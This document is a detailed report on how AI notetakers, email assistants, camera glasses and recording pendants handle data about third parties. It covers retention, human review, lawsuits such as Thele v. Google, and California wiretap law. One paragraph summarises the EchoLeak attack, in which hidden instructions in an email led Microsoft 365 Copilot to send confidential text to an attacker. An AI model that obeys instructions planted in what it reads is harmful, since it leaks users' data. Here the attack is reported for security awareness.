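Waninger filed her lawsuit eighteen months after the call. The most damaging line in it comes from a conversation she did not hear. Without the transcript, she would have had only a vague explanation and perhaps a suspicion. Employees have always made remarks like the one she alleges, but the person being dismissed rarely received a written copy.

Transcripts last because nobody has to decide to keep them. Granola stores them indefinitely by default, and Otter's *Data retention policy* sets no fixed limit. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a company that expects a lawsuit must stop deleting documents that may matter to it. The record of a call that would have been deleted after 30 days may then have to be kept for years. Littler's *AI Transcription and Note-Taking Technologies* warns employers that detailed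 transcripts make this exchange of documents more expensive, since lawyers have to read them.

It is less clear how much weight a court will give an AI transcript. FordHarrison's *Virtual Termination Meetings and AI* notes that nobody yet knows whether the court will admit Waninger's transcript as evidence. Transcription software gets words wrong and can attribute a remark to the wrong person. Granola deletes the audio, so nobody can check a disputed line. Deleting it protects Carla's voice, but if the transcript wrongly shows her agreeing to a price, she has no recording to prove the error.

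Lawyers worry most about privilege, the rule that keeps a client's conversations with a lawyer out of court. The client can lose this protection by sharing the conversation with an outsider, and a transcription company might count as one. ABC News reports that in February 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered a criminal defendant to give prosecutors documents he had written for his lawyers, because he had shared them with Anthropic's Claude. That defendant chose to use a chatbot, so the case doesn't settle whether a client loses privilege when someone else's notetaker joins a call with a lawyer.

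Clients' conversations can also become the subject of a dispute between other people. Law360's *Advisory Co. Says Ex-Worker Stole Client Data Via AI Notes* describes a Colorado lawsuit in which an advisory firm accuses a former employee of using an unapproved notetaker to record confidential client meetings before she left for a competitor. The firm is suing over its trade secrets, but the meetings also covered its clients' private business.

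### How employers and lawyers have reacted

Some professionals object to notetakers. Amy Dufrane, head of HRCI, which certifies human resources staff, told ABC News that she didn't think companies should use them at all. Justin Daniels, a corporate lawyer at Baker Donelson, said that he does not discuss anything of substance until the notetaker is off. Dufrane suggests that people who feel awkward about objecting say that company policy forbids recording the meeting.

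Most law firms recommend limiting AI notetakers rather than banning them. Clifford Chance advises companies to approve particular tools, disable automatic sharing and keep notetakers out of especially sensitive discussions. Barnes & Thornburg wants companies to find out which tools their staff already use and to block unapproved ones before anyone links a calendar to them. The Employer Handbook recommends keeping notetakers out of dismissals and calls with lawyers, while Parker Poe's *Your AI Notetaker Is Still Listening* (2026) urges employers to think carefully before allowing one into every meeting.

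Much of this advice is meant to protect employers from their own records. If Marathon had followed it, Waninger would not have received the transcript and would probably never have learned of the alleged remark. The Employer Handbook also advises managers to limit discussions about a replacement to the requirements of the job. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* recommends telling everyone about the notetaker and getting a clear yes from each person, which would do more for bystanders.

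In April 2026, Google gave administrators a Google Meet setting that requires participants to agree before automatic notes, recording or transcription begin (Google, *Require explicit consent for take notes with Gemini recordings and transcripts*, 2026). The setting is off by default and works only on supported devices. It applies to Meet's own tools, so it presumably doesn't affect a separate program, such as Granola, running on a participant's laptop.

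## What happens when someone else's assistant reads your email?

The sender of an email has no chance to notice an AI assistant and object to it, as someone in a meeting might with a bot. The assistant belongs to the recipient and follows only the recipient's settings. Gmail, for example, can show the recipient an AI summary of a message without telling the sender.

### How an email assistant works

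When a user asks an assistant such as Google's Gemini about their email, software searches the mailbox for relevant messages and copies their text into the model's input, next to the request. The model writes its answer from that text, so it does not need to have memorised the inbox. Google (2026) explains in a privacy guide for business customers that Gemini can search Gmail, Drive, Calendar and Chat this way, limited to material the user has permission to open. That rule stops Anna's colleagues from reading her mail through Gemini, but it does not stop Gemini from searching what other people send her, because she has permission to open every message in her own inbox.

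According to Google's *Summarize an email thread with an AI Overview*, some summaries appear without a request when the user opens a thread. They cover the main points and replies and, on a phone, can also include a task and its deadline.

Elif, one of the clients on the earlier call, emails Anna to say that her firm will renew its contract only if the price falls. She adds, in confidence, that the firm may soon make Dmitri redundant. A month later, Anna asks Gemini to brief her before a meeting with the client, and it finds Elif's message. The briefing may mention the redundancy and leave out the request to keep it quiet. If Anna pastes the briefing into a shared document, her colleagues will learn of Dmitri's possible redundancy before he does. Anna could have forwarded the email, but then she would probably have noticed that she was passing on a secret.

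A summary can also get Elif's position wrong. If it leaves out the condition about the price, Anna may think the renewal is settled. Google warns that Gemini's suggestions may be inaccurate and gives users a button to report mistakes, but Elif never sees the summary and so can't report mistakes in it.

Elif has few ways to stop Gemini from reading what she sends Anna. Client-side encryption, which scrambles content so that Google cannot read it, can restrict Gemini's access. Google also says Gemini will not retrieve a file if its owner's organisation has barred the user from downloading, printing or copying it. If Elif's firm used Google's business software, she could put the sensitive part in a restricted file and send Anna a link, but hardly anyone will do that for a passing remark in an email.

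Anna may also use an assistant that her email provider does not control. In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) recorded the network traffic of the ten most popular AI browser assistants, extensions that summarise or answer questions about the open page. Nine of the ten relied on a remote server to write their answers. Several sent the page's full code to the server, and one, Merlin, collected medical records from a university health portal. An extension with this access could presumably read webmail too, and Google's promises about Gemini would not bind its developer.

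### What providers keep and train on

Google's *Here's how we built Gmail to keep your data secure and private* (April 2026) states that the company does not train Gemini on personal emails and that Gemini in Gmail does not keep data after finishing a task. Other Google pages show that these protections depend on where Anna uses Gemini and on whose account.

| Where Anna uses Gemini | How long Google keeps her requests and the answers | Training and human review |
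|---|---|---|
| Inside Gmail, personal account | Does not store them without her permission | No training of generative models on her content |
| In the separate Gemini app, personal account | 18 months by default; up to three years if a person has reviewed the chat | Both possible if her "Keep activity" setting is on |
| Inside Gmail, work account | From 90 days to indefinitely, as her employer decides | Neither outside her organisation without permission |
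| In the separate Gemini app, work account | 18 months by default, 36 at most, if history is on | Neither outside her organisation without permission |

Senders are most exposed when the recipient uses the personal Gemini app. Google's *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet* warns that if personal users share their mail with the app, Google may use that data to train models. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, about a feature that connects the app to a user's Gmail and photos, describes a narrower use: Google does not train directly on the inbox, but it does train on prompts and answers after taking steps to filter or obscure personal data. An answer about Elif's email contains some of what she wrote, so how well the filter works matters to her at least as much as to Anna.

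Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) is unusually direct about people like Elif. It states that Google processes "personal data about others" that the user has given to the app in order to summarise an email from a named contact. For users in Europe, Google bases this on legitimate interests, a legal ground that does not require Elif's consent. The notice also tells users not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see, so the warning goes to Anna even though the confidential information is Elif's.

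Google disconnects a chat from Anna's account before sending it to outside reviewers. This hides who asked the question, but Elif's name could still be in the text. Google keeps the reviewed copy for up to three years, even if Anna deletes the chat. If Anna turns off "Keep activity", Google won't use her future chats for training unless she sends feedback. It still keeps them for 72 hours and may have people check them for safety reasons.

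An email can also leave the mailbox through feedback. When business users rate one of Gemini's answers in Gmail, Google can receive both the answer and the messages it drew on, unless the user unticks the boxes that share the prompt and output. Google may keep this feedback for up to 18 months, but does not train its generative models on it.

Microsoft has made a similar promise about training since it announced Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for business customers, in 2023. It says it does not train the underlying models on customers' prompts or on the emails and files that Copilot retrieves. As with Google's business terms, the promise is to the customer, which may not be the sender's company.

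Elif can't easily tell which of these terms apply, because an address at Anna's firm doesn't show whether Google or Microsoft runs the mailbox, let alone whether Anna has connected another assistant to it.

The default settings also depend on the recipient. Google says Gmail's "smart features", which include Gemini, are off by default for users in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Japan. For organisations elsewhere, they are on by default, although administrators and users can change this. If Elif in Berlin emails Anna in California, Anna's default applies, even though the features are off by default where Elif lives.

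Google says it may use people's data to improve smart features while the features are on, and that what it has learned may persist after the user turns them off or deletes the data.

### When assistants expose confidential mail

In February 2026, Microsoft acknowledged a fault that had let its Copilot assistant summarise emails labelled confidential, even where a company had set rules to prevent this. The fault affected users' own drafts and sent mail, but replies often quote the email they answer, so other people's words were probably included. Microsoft said that nobody had gained access to anything they were not already allowed to see. That is some reassurance to senders, although the confidential label had not worked as intended.

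An outsider could do more damage by giving the assistant instructions. In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a demonstration attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that used an ordinary-looking email containing hidden instructions. If the recipient later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with genuine ones, follow the hidden instructions, and put confidential text into a web address that sent it to the attacker, all without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected.

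Companies have since added defences. Google says that Gemini checks for malicious content before it acts on a request and can exclude the content or block the action. But Google still warns that Gemini can make mistakes, such as unexpectedly sharing a user's data with third parties. An attacker who has never written to Elif could therefore get her message by writing to Anna.

### *Thele v. Google*

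In November 2025, two Google account holders filed the main US lawsuit over Gemini in Gmail in a California federal court, hoping to represent other users. They alleged that Google used to ask people to opt in to Gemini but later switched it on by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet. Insurance Journal (2025) quotes their claim that Google could then exploit "literally every email and attachment sent and received" in users' accounts unless users found the setting to stop it. They sued under CIPA, California's wiretap statute, among other laws.

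Google denies wrongdoing. About ten days after the lawsuit became public, it responded to news reports about Gmail and AI training by saying that it had "not changed anyone's settings" and that smart features had existed for years. BGR's *Google Does Not Read Your Gmail To Train Gemini AI Models* adds that the security company Malwarebytes, which had published one such report, corrected it. The two sides' accounts may be more compatible than they seem. If someone already had smart features switched on, Google could add Gemini to those features without changing the setting, and the user would still have a new AI tool they had not asked for.

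On July 7, 2026, Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case for lack of *standing*, without deciding whether the defendant broke the law. Under Article III of the US Constitution, federal courts can hear a lawsuit only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury, or faces a real threat of one, that the defendant caused and the court can remedy.

Wise found that the plaintiffs had listed financial, medical and employment information that Gemini "could have" learned, but had not identified any personal data that it had accessed or used. Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026) quotes her as saying that they had not seen their data used in "targeted advertisements, personalized suggestions, or other changes in their services". The plaintiffs also wanted an order to stop Google in future, but Wise held that they had no standing for that either, since they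 could remove any risk by turning the feature off.

Wen, whose law firm defends technology companies in class actions, thinks the decision could matter well beyond Google as more people bring privacy claims over AI. But the judge's objection may be easy to answer. A user who kept a screenshot of an AI Overview summarising a medical email could show that Gemini had processed that message, though a court might still ask what harm this did.

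Another recent ruling suggests that such details are not always enough. *Wiretapping Suit Meets Triple Defeat* (Inside Class Actions, 2026) describes a lawsuit over tracking software on food bank websites. The plaintiffs alleged that the software collected information about their financial hardship and disabilities, and that a third party used this information to target them with advertisements. The court still found that they had not adequately alleged standing to sue the food banks. It relied on *Popa v. Microsoft*, a 2025 decision in which the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states rejected a claim over the tracking of a shopper's visit to a pet supplies website.

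Wise gave the Gmail users 21 days to amend their complaint. MLex's *Gmail users filed amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reported the amended complaint on August 18. In it, the users accuse Google of secretly enabling Gemini to scan emails, messages and video chats, and of presenting the feature as opt-in while turning it on by default. The case was still pending in October.

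### The senders who sued before

*Thele* does not address someone like Elif, who has no account with the company that processes her message. People without Gmail accounts sued Google in the 2010s, when it scanned messages to choose advertisements. In one group of cases, Google argued that people who send email must expect the recipient's provider to process it, just as someone who writes to a business colleague must expect that an assistant may open the letter. In 2013, Judge Lucy Koh refused to accept that people agreed to have their mail scanned for advertising simply by writing to a Gmail address. The following year, she declined to let the plaintiffs proceed as a class because whether they had consented would vary from person to person, and the litigation ended without a trial.

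Daniel Matera avoided part of that problem in 2015 by suing only on behalf of people who had no Gmail account and had never accepted Google's terms. In *Matera v. Google*, he alleged that Google had intercepted their emails to and from Gmail users in breach of CIPA and the federal wiretap statute. Koh held in 2016 that he had standing because an unlawful interception could be a concrete injury even without further loss.

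Koh rejected the parties' first settlement in 2017, partly because the proposed notice did not make clear to senders what Google would still do with their mail. That June, Google announced it would stop using the content of personal Gmail accounts to personalise ads. In 2018 she approved a second settlement, which required Google to change its practices and paid the plaintiffs' lawyers about $2.2 million. The senders received no money, and no court decided whether the scanning had been illegal. Google still says it does not scan Gmail for advertising.

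If Elif sued over Gemini today, under the reasoning in *Thele* she would need to show that Gemini had used her message. This would be harder for her than for Anna, because she cannot open Anna's mailbox or see Anna's requests. Wise refused to consider an order against Google because the plaintiffs could switch the feature off. It might help Elif that she cannot switch it off in Anna's mailbox, but she would still need to show a real threat of future harm, perhaps by pointing out that she writes to Anna every week.

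Elif might also choose a state court, where standing rules can be less strict (Bleicher and Landis, 2026, *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*). Bleicher and Landis describe a woman who phoned a Chipotle restaurant, reached an AI voice agent made by SoundHound, and sued the company in California under state law alone. They think she probably left out the federal claim to keep her case in state court.

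### Is a summary any different from a spam filter?

Email providers have run software over incoming mail for decades, and few senders complain about spam filters. A filter examines messages from people who have never agreed to its terms, before the recipient has seen them, and users' spam reports can help to improve it. If that is acceptable, it may seem odd to object when a similar system summarises a long message for Anna. She is entitled to read the message and may ask a human assistant to read it for her.

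If Gemini summarises Elif's email for Anna and then keeps nothing, the automated reading itself is a small intrusion, arguably smaller than if Anna had given the email to a secretary. The main risk to Elif is then a bad summary.

The comparison with a spam filter is weaker once the assistant keeps its answers or draws on several messages. A spam filter's label, such as "junk" or "not junk", reveals almost nothing about Dmitri's job, whereas a summary repeats the substance of the message. An assistant can also combine Elif's remark with something Carla wrote a year earlier and infer something that neither of them wrote to Anna. PC Gamer quotes Google's explanation that Gemini may use "summaries, excerpts, generated media, and inferences" from a user's emails and files to answer prompts.

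The purpose also differs. A provider could hardly run a usable email service without filtering spam, and senders benefit because their messages don't get lost among junk. In the earlier Gmail cases, Koh read the federal exception for a provider's ordinary business narrowly and did not accept that it covered ad scanning merely because the scanning made Google money. Summaries fall somewhere between spam filtering and ad scanning, since they serve the recipient but Gmail worked for years without them.

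Elif would notice the difference most if she asked Anna to delete the email. Once Anna deletes it, a spam filter is unlikely to hold anything that would tell a reader about Dmitri. But if Anna had asked the Gemini app about the message, the answer could stay in her chat history for 18 months by default, and Elif would not know to ask her to delete that too.

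## What do camera glasses and recording pendants take from strangers?

Camera glasses and recording pendants record people who happen to be nearby and may never speak to the wearer. Most of the evidence concerns Meta's glasses, which dominate the market. What happens to a stranger's picture depends mainly on whether the wearer took an ordinary photo or asked the AI a question about the scene.

### What sets off the camera

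Wearers of Ray-Ban Meta glasses take a photo or video by pressing a button on the frame or saying a command that begins with "Hey Meta". A small white light on the front should then warn other people. The pictures sync to the wearer's phone. According to UploadVR's *Subcontractors See Intimate Meta AI Visual Queries From Smart Glasses*, Meta does not look at them, show them to contractors or train AI on them. Carleton University notes that wearers can also livestream to Meta's social media platforms.

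When Meta first let wearers ask Meta AI about what they were looking at, in early 2024, they had to say "Hey Meta, look and tell me" before the glasses took a picture. Late that year, Meta let the assistant determine from the question whether it needed a picture, so "translate this menu" was enough. TLfDI's *Anfrage zur datenschutzrechtlichen Zulässigkeit von Smart Glasses im Krankenhausdienst* (2026), a letter from Thuringia's data protection authority about wearing the glasses on hospital duty, explains that the phone can send the picture straight to Meta for processing.

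Suppose Anna wears a pair on a tram. Gita, a stranger, sits opposite her with a hospital letter open on her lap.

| What Anna does | What the glasses take | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Presses the button | A photo or video of Gita | Anna's phone, and wherever Anna later posts it |
| Asks Meta AI to translate the sign above Gita's head | A still picture and Anna's question | Meta's servers, and sometimes a human reviewer |
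| Holds a running conversation with Live AI, a feature for the US and Canada | Speech and sometimes video clips | Meta's servers, and sometimes a human reviewer |
| Livestreams the journey | Continuous video and sound | Meta's platform and Anna's audience |

Public anger has centred on ordinary filming. Fortune (2026) describes wearers who filmed themselves with women and posted the footage, often without the women realising. Nicolaus (2026), in *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen*, mentions two suspected cases in Germany, one by the Alster in Hamburg and one at the Munich Oktoberfest. In July 2026 the British company Monopoly Events banned Meta glasses and other wearable recorders from its Comic-Con events after visitors and celebrity guests raised concerns. Such filming need not involve Meta's AI, but images posted afterwards may be used to train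 it. PPC Land (2026) notes that since May 2025 Meta has trained its models on the public posts of adult users in the EU, which could include a picture of Gita if Anna posted one.

Anna asks only about the sign, but the camera's wide-angle lens captures far more, including Gita's face and letter. These may be shared more widely than they would have been in a photo. Anna may not think she has taken a picture at all, so she is unlikely to warn anyone or check afterwards who was in it.

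The same feature can greatly help people who cannot see the sign. In July 2026 Meta donated 15,000 pairs of glasses to visually impaired adults in Ireland, who may need the people in front of them described as much as the objects.

### Who else looks at the picture

Meta sends some of the assistant's answers to contractors, who judge whether the answers are useful or accurate. Contractors also label and describe objects in pictures and videos to train the AI to interpret them. Meta says it filters the data before contractors see it to protect people's privacy, including by blurring faces and number plates.

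Accounts differ on how much say the wearer has in this. Gioino (2026), in *Meta promised it wouldn’t spy on you with its AI smart glasses*, writes that the reviewed footage came from users who had opted in to sharing data for AI training. UploadVR writes that Meta AI offers no way to opt out of human review. The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards* reports that Meta's privacy policy requires active consent before the company stores voice recordings to improve its products, but users cannot turn off the processing of speech, text and images that the assistant needs to work.

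Some of the confusion probably comes from treating storage, review and training as one setting. The rules may also vary by country. Hamburg's data protection authority, which examined the glasses in 2025 and 2026, found that in Europe Meta trains on users' exchanges with its AI unless they object.

Gita has none of these choices. The Hamburg authority found that Meta does let third parties object to training, but the procedure is much more cumbersome than the wearer's and does not cover data Meta has already used. To object, Gita would also have to know that a stranger on a tram had asked a question while she was in the frame.

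### The reviewers in Nairobi

In late February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published an investigation of this review work. They worked with Naipanoi Lepapa, a freelance journalist based in Kenya, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). Their main sources worked at Sama, a Nairobi company that labelled images, video and speech for Meta. The newspapers spoke to more than 30 Sama employees, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). They also spoke to former Meta employees in the United States.

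The workers described clips of people using the toilet, undressing and having sex. They had also seen bank cards, documents and wearers watching pornography. In at least one case, glasses left on a bedside table had filmed the owner's partner without the partner's consent. One worker told the newspapers, "I don't think they know, because if they knew they wouldn't be recording."

Much of the coverage treated this as a danger to the glasses' owners. Some clips probably showed owners, in a mirror for instance, but a camera on someone's face mostly films other people. Those people had not bought anything from Meta or read its terms.

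The workers said they sometimes saw faces that Meta's filter should have blurred, and a former Meta employee confirmed that it misses some, especially in difficult light. Even a perfect face filter would not remove a tattoo, a name on a letter or a recognisable bedroom. Sama's reviewers also read transcripts of conversations with the assistant to check its answers, and some of these discussed crimes and protests.

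Sama banned phones and recording devices from the rooms where people did this work and put cameras everywhere. These precautions make a leak less likely, but they also kept workers from taking out clips that could prove what they had seen. The most serious claims therefore rest on testimony from people who had signed strict confidentiality agreements and feared for their jobs. The number of sources and the partial confirmation from former Meta staff make the account credible, but nobody outside Meta can tell how common such clips were.

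A Meta spokesperson said that when users share content with Meta AI, "we sometimes use contractors to review this data", as its privacy policy states. Other companies have also had people review recordings from voice assistants. After The Guardian reported in 2019 that contractors were hearing private conversations through Siri, Apple made human review opt-in. A kitchen microphone picks up visitors too, but a wearable camera will be around many more strangers because it goes wherever its owner goes.

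### After the investigation

Less than two months after the newspapers published their findings, Meta ended its contract with Sama. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses see* reports that Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 employees on April 16, 2026. Meta told the BBC that Sama "don't meet our standards", which Sama rejects. A Kenyan workers' organisation alleges that Meta ended the contract because the staff had spoken out. Meta has not addressed the allegation, according to SigmaLive's *Meta layoffs after smart glasses explicit footage claims*.

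The timing raises suspicion but does not establish why Meta ended the contract. More important for bystanders, Meta never said it would stop using human reviewers, so the work has presumably moved elsewhere. Regulators in the United Kingdom and Kenya opened investigations. Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, reported in November that Sama had told its creditors it was winding down and selling its assets.

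Two Americans, Gina Bartone and Mateo Canu, sued Meta and Luxottica of America in a California federal court on March 4, 2026, seeking to represent other users as well. They say Meta promised glasses "designed for privacy, controlled by you" while sending recordings to its servers and then to workers in Kenya. On August 31 their lawyers amended the complaint to include people who had never bought or worn the glasses and did not know that wearers had recorded them.

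The amended complaint distinguishes being filmed from what happens to the footage afterwards. Hong (2026), in *‘Feeding the beast’*, quotes its argument that even a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to a recording "cannot have consented to the mass amalgamation of their data". Brewer made much the same point about Otter. The argument is stronger for camera glasses, because many people know that cameras record, but few would guess that a wearer's question about a street sign could lead to a contractor on another continent seeing their picture.

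Meta told Fortune that it disagreed with the allegations and would fight them. No court has ruled on them yet. Bystanders may also face the problem that defeated the Gmail users in *Thele*, where the judge wanted to know which of their data Google's AI had used. Gita has no account to check, and Anna may not remember the question.

Brian Hall, a privacy lawyer at Stubbs Alderton & Markiles, told Fortune that he worried most about the people on camera. In his view, American privacy laws protect wearers and their ability to manage their own data.

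### What Hamburg found inside the glasses

On September 10, 2026, the Hamburg authority, which oversees Meta's services in Germany, published a report on its tests. It also judged that recording people outside the wearer's close family and friends would usually be unlawful, according to MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026).

The investigators took apart a first-generation Ray-Ban Meta Wayfarer (2023) and compared its light with the second generation's. They also installed the Meta AI app on an Android phone, examined the files it stored there and monitored its network traffic. They could decrypt only one stream, which sent Meta diagnostic details such as the phone's model and a lasting identifier. Encryption hid most of the rest, and they could not read the memory chip in the glasses. The report therefore provides much better evidence about the light and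 the app than about which pictures of strangers reach Meta.

The light behaves differently depending on the model and on what the wearer is doing:

- For a photo, the first-generation light flashes brightly for about a second.
- During a video, the first-generation light alternates between dim and bright. The second-generation light switches between off and bright, which the investigators found somewhat easier to notice.
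- When the wearer asks Meta AI about the surroundings, the first-generation light glows only dimly. On the second generation it stays off.

Gita would therefore have the least warning of the kind of capture most likely to reach a reviewer. In response to the Swedish investigation, Meta had said that the light always comes on when the glasses capture an image, and UploadVR accepted this. Hamburg's result for the second-generation glasses contradicts Meta's claim, unless Meta changed the software in between.

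In sunlight, the investigators could hardly see the light on either model. Someone had to stand close to the wearer and look almost straight at the frame to notice it reliably. Nicolaus points out that the report does not give the distances and angles they tried. Readers therefore can't tell how many metres away the warning fails, though the general finding is plausible for a very small light on a sunny street.

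The glasses are supposed to stop recording if someone covers the light. Hamburg's investigators showed that people can defeat this safeguard. In August, Brandsit's *Meta’s smart glasses are raising concerns. Germany is seeking clarification* reported that Meta was extending its protections to address attempts to damage the light.

The investigators also found gaps in deletion. Suppose Gita notices the glasses after all and asks Anna to delete whatever she has just recorded. When Hamburg tested the app in autumn 2025, users could not delete all their chats with Meta AI at once. An update in spring 2026 added a button for this, but the questions from those chats also remain in a separate "Voice Activity Log" in another menu, which Anna would have to clear too. If she withdraws her permission for Meta to store voice recordings, Meta stops saving new ones but keeps the old ones. That setting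 is several menus deep under the device settings, not on the app's "Data & Privacy" page. Anna could easily believe she had done as Gita asked when she had not.

### Recordings nobody asked for

Some of the clips that shocked the reviewers may have been recorded by accident. UploadVR suggests that Meta made such accidents more likely when it let the assistant decide whether to take a picture. Before the change, an accidental capture required the glasses to wrongly detect both "Hey Meta" and a request to look. Afterwards, it could happen if they wrongly detected "Hey Meta" and then mistook the next remark for a question about something in view.

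Hamburg's tests are more reassuring. "Hey Meta" rarely activated the glasses unless the wearer said it, apparently because of how the five microphones are positioned in the frame. False activations were rare and came from similar-sounding words such as "metamorphosis". The glasses generally detected the mistake and stopped recording.

A rare fault can still affect many people when a product sells in the millions. If one pair in a hundred started recording by mistake once a week, the seven million pairs EssilorLuxottica sold in 2025 would make about 70,000 unintended recordings a week. That rate is an illustration, as neither Meta nor Hamburg has published an actual figure.

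Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says* reports that another user sued Meta in a California federal court in October 2026, alleging that his glasses recorded several of his communications when he had not said the trigger words. His claim fits poorly with Hamburg's results, but the authority tested a small number of glasses in a laboratory and could not have ruled out every fault.

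If he is right, his glasses also recorded the people he was talking to. His app logs voice commands with the time and the assistant's reply, so an owner might spot an entry they did not recognise, but the people he was talking to have no such log.

### Can the glasses recognise a face?

Software can find a face in a picture without identifying the person. The Meta AI app does this when it places a circle over faces in some of the images it stores. Face recognition also compares the face with others on file to identify the person. To recognise Gita on a second tram ride, the glasses or the app would need to have kept some measurement of her face from the first.

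Hamburg's investigators unexpectedly found tables in the app's database with names such as "face_group" and "face_low_confidence_pair". The names suggest software that sorts pictures by person and marks uncertain matches. All the tables were empty, and tests found no sign that the glasses were identifying anyone. The authority concluded that Meta had laid the groundwork for face recognition but had no evidence that it was in use.

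According to PPC Land, WIRED and the Electronic Frontier Foundation reported in June 2026 that the face recognition software was already in place, and that someone could trigger it by hand to identify people the glasses had encountered before. Meta changed the software at the end of that month so that this no longer worked.

PPC Land thinks the two results differ because Hamburg tested one fixed version of the software, while the feature existed only briefly. This is consistent with the dates, since Hamburg tested the app in autumn 2025 and requested its data from Meta in March and April 2026, before the June reports. The two sides also seem to have asked different questions. Hamburg looked for recognition that was running, while WIRED and the Electronic Frontier Foundation found that people could make it run. If nobody had triggered the feature, its tables would be empty, as Hamburg found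 them.

So there is no good evidence that ordinary owners' glasses have been identifying passers-by. But Meta removed the capability with a software change and could presumably restore it the same way to millions of glasses that people already own, without changing how the glasses look to Gita.

### Pendants that listen all day

A recording pendant has no camera, but it may listen for hours without anyone pressing a button or saying a trigger word. A pendant that summarises conversations has to pick up everyone's voice, while Meta's glasses respond mainly to their wearer's.

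Bee, which Amazon bought in 2025, makes a small microphone that people wear on the wrist or clip to their clothes. Its app turns the day's conversations into summaries and reminders. At the time of the sale, Bee promised not to store audio or use it to train AI, and let users delete their data at any time. But the app did keep what the AI had learned from the conversations. If Anna wore one to lunch and Carla talked about her own chemotherapy, Anna's app could keep a note about Carla's illness even though the audio would be gone within moments.

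Bee had also said it planned to record only people who had agreed aloud. That would help Carla more than any setting on Meta's glasses helps Gita. But it would be hard to build without intruding in another way, because a device that leaves out one person's words must first tell that person's voice from the others at the table.

Friend, a pendant that went on sale for $129, listens continuously and sends its owner messages about what it hears. When its founder, Avi Schiffmann, announced it in 2024, the company said it would keep no audio or transcripts beyond the model's context window, the amount of text an AI model can take in at once. A model that handles 750,000 words could hold about 80 hours of continuous speech. By the time buyers received the pendant in 2025, Friend's privacy policy ruled out selling data for marketing but allowed the company to use it for research and personalisation.

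Both companies made these promises to the person who bought the device. Someone at the next table might well mistake a Friend pendant for jewellery, and would have no reason to look the promises up.

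## Whose consent does US wiretap law require?

In most US states, someone who runs a notetaker or wears a recording pendant may record their own conversations without asking the other people in them, because federal law and most state laws require only one party's consent. The plaintiffs suing Otter, Granola, Google and Sharp all rely on the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), which requires consent from all parties.

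### The federal rule and the stricter states

The federal Wiretap Act makes it a crime to use a device to capture the contents of other people's calls, conversations or electronic messages. Private people and companies are exempt if they take part in the communication, or if one participant has agreed in advance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy*, violators can face up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000, or $500,000 for an organisation. Victims can also sue for damages and lawyers' fees.

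States may set stricter rules. Bloomberg Government lists nine that require all-party consent: California, Florida, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, Montana, New Hampshire, Pennsylvania and Washington. Most others, including New York and Texas, follow the one-party rule. Delaware is hard to classify because PInow, a directory of private investigators, quotes two contradictory Delaware statutes. One forbids intercepting a private conversation without everyone's consent, and the other allows it with one person's consent.

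### What CIPA forbids

California passed CIPA in 1967. Three of its sections matter most for AI tools:

- Section 631 forbids anyone to read or learn the contents of a message without the consent of all parties while it is in transit, or while someone is sending or receiving it in California. It also covers those who help.
- Section 632 forbids using an electronic device to eavesdrop on or record a confidential communication without the consent of all parties.
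- Section 632.7, as Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023) sets it out, forbids recording a call that involves a cellular or cordless phone without the consent of all parties, whether or not the call is confidential.

Whether section 631 applies depends on when a company learns the words. Otter and Granola transcribe speech while people are talking, so the plaintiffs can argue that the companies learn the words in transit. *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the claims over real-time interception survived Otter's motion to dismiss. Granola discards the audio, but that may not help it. O'Connell's *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability* points out that CIPA forbids learning what people said, even if nobody stores the sound.

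Section 631 probably would not apply to Recall, because Recall copied Carla's WhatsApp message after it had reached Anna's laptop. It probably would not apply to an email assistant that searches old mail either. Courts also do not treat a participant in a conversation as intercepting it under this section, so plaintiffs have to argue that the vendor is an outsider.

Under section 632, a communication is confidential if the circumstances suggest that at least one party wants to keep it among the participants. The definition excludes public gatherings and any situation where the parties may reasonably expect someone to overhear or record them. In *Flanagan v. Flanagan* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that a conversation is confidential if a party reasonably expects that nobody is listening in or recording. A call can therefore be confidential even if Carla knows that Anna will tell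 Ben what she said.

Section 632 also covers face-to-face conversations, so it could apply to a pendant that Anna wears to lunch with Carla. A loud conversation at the next table would be a weaker case. None of the three sections would help Gita if the glasses on the tram captured only an image of her face, because those sections protect communications.

Section 632.7 is easier to use because the plaintiff does not have to prove confidentiality. Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis (2026), in *The Wave Continues to Build*, call this a "significantly lower threshold". It helps the woman who phoned Chipotle and reached SoundHound's voice agent, since few people would consider a lunch order confidential. It might also help Dmitri if he dialled in to the video call from a cellular phone. But the section lists particular pairs of phones, such as a cellular phone and a landline, and a court would have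 to decide whether a video meeting counts as the second phone in a pair.

Anyone whose rights under CIPA are violated can sue for $5,000 per violation or three times their actual damages, whichever is greater, even if they suffered no actual damages. GovBuddy's *SB 690* (2026) reproduces the latest text of section 637.2, which contains this rule. Public.Law's *Penal Code section 632* also lists criminal penalties for a first offence, which are a fine of up to $2,500 per violation, imprisonment, or both.

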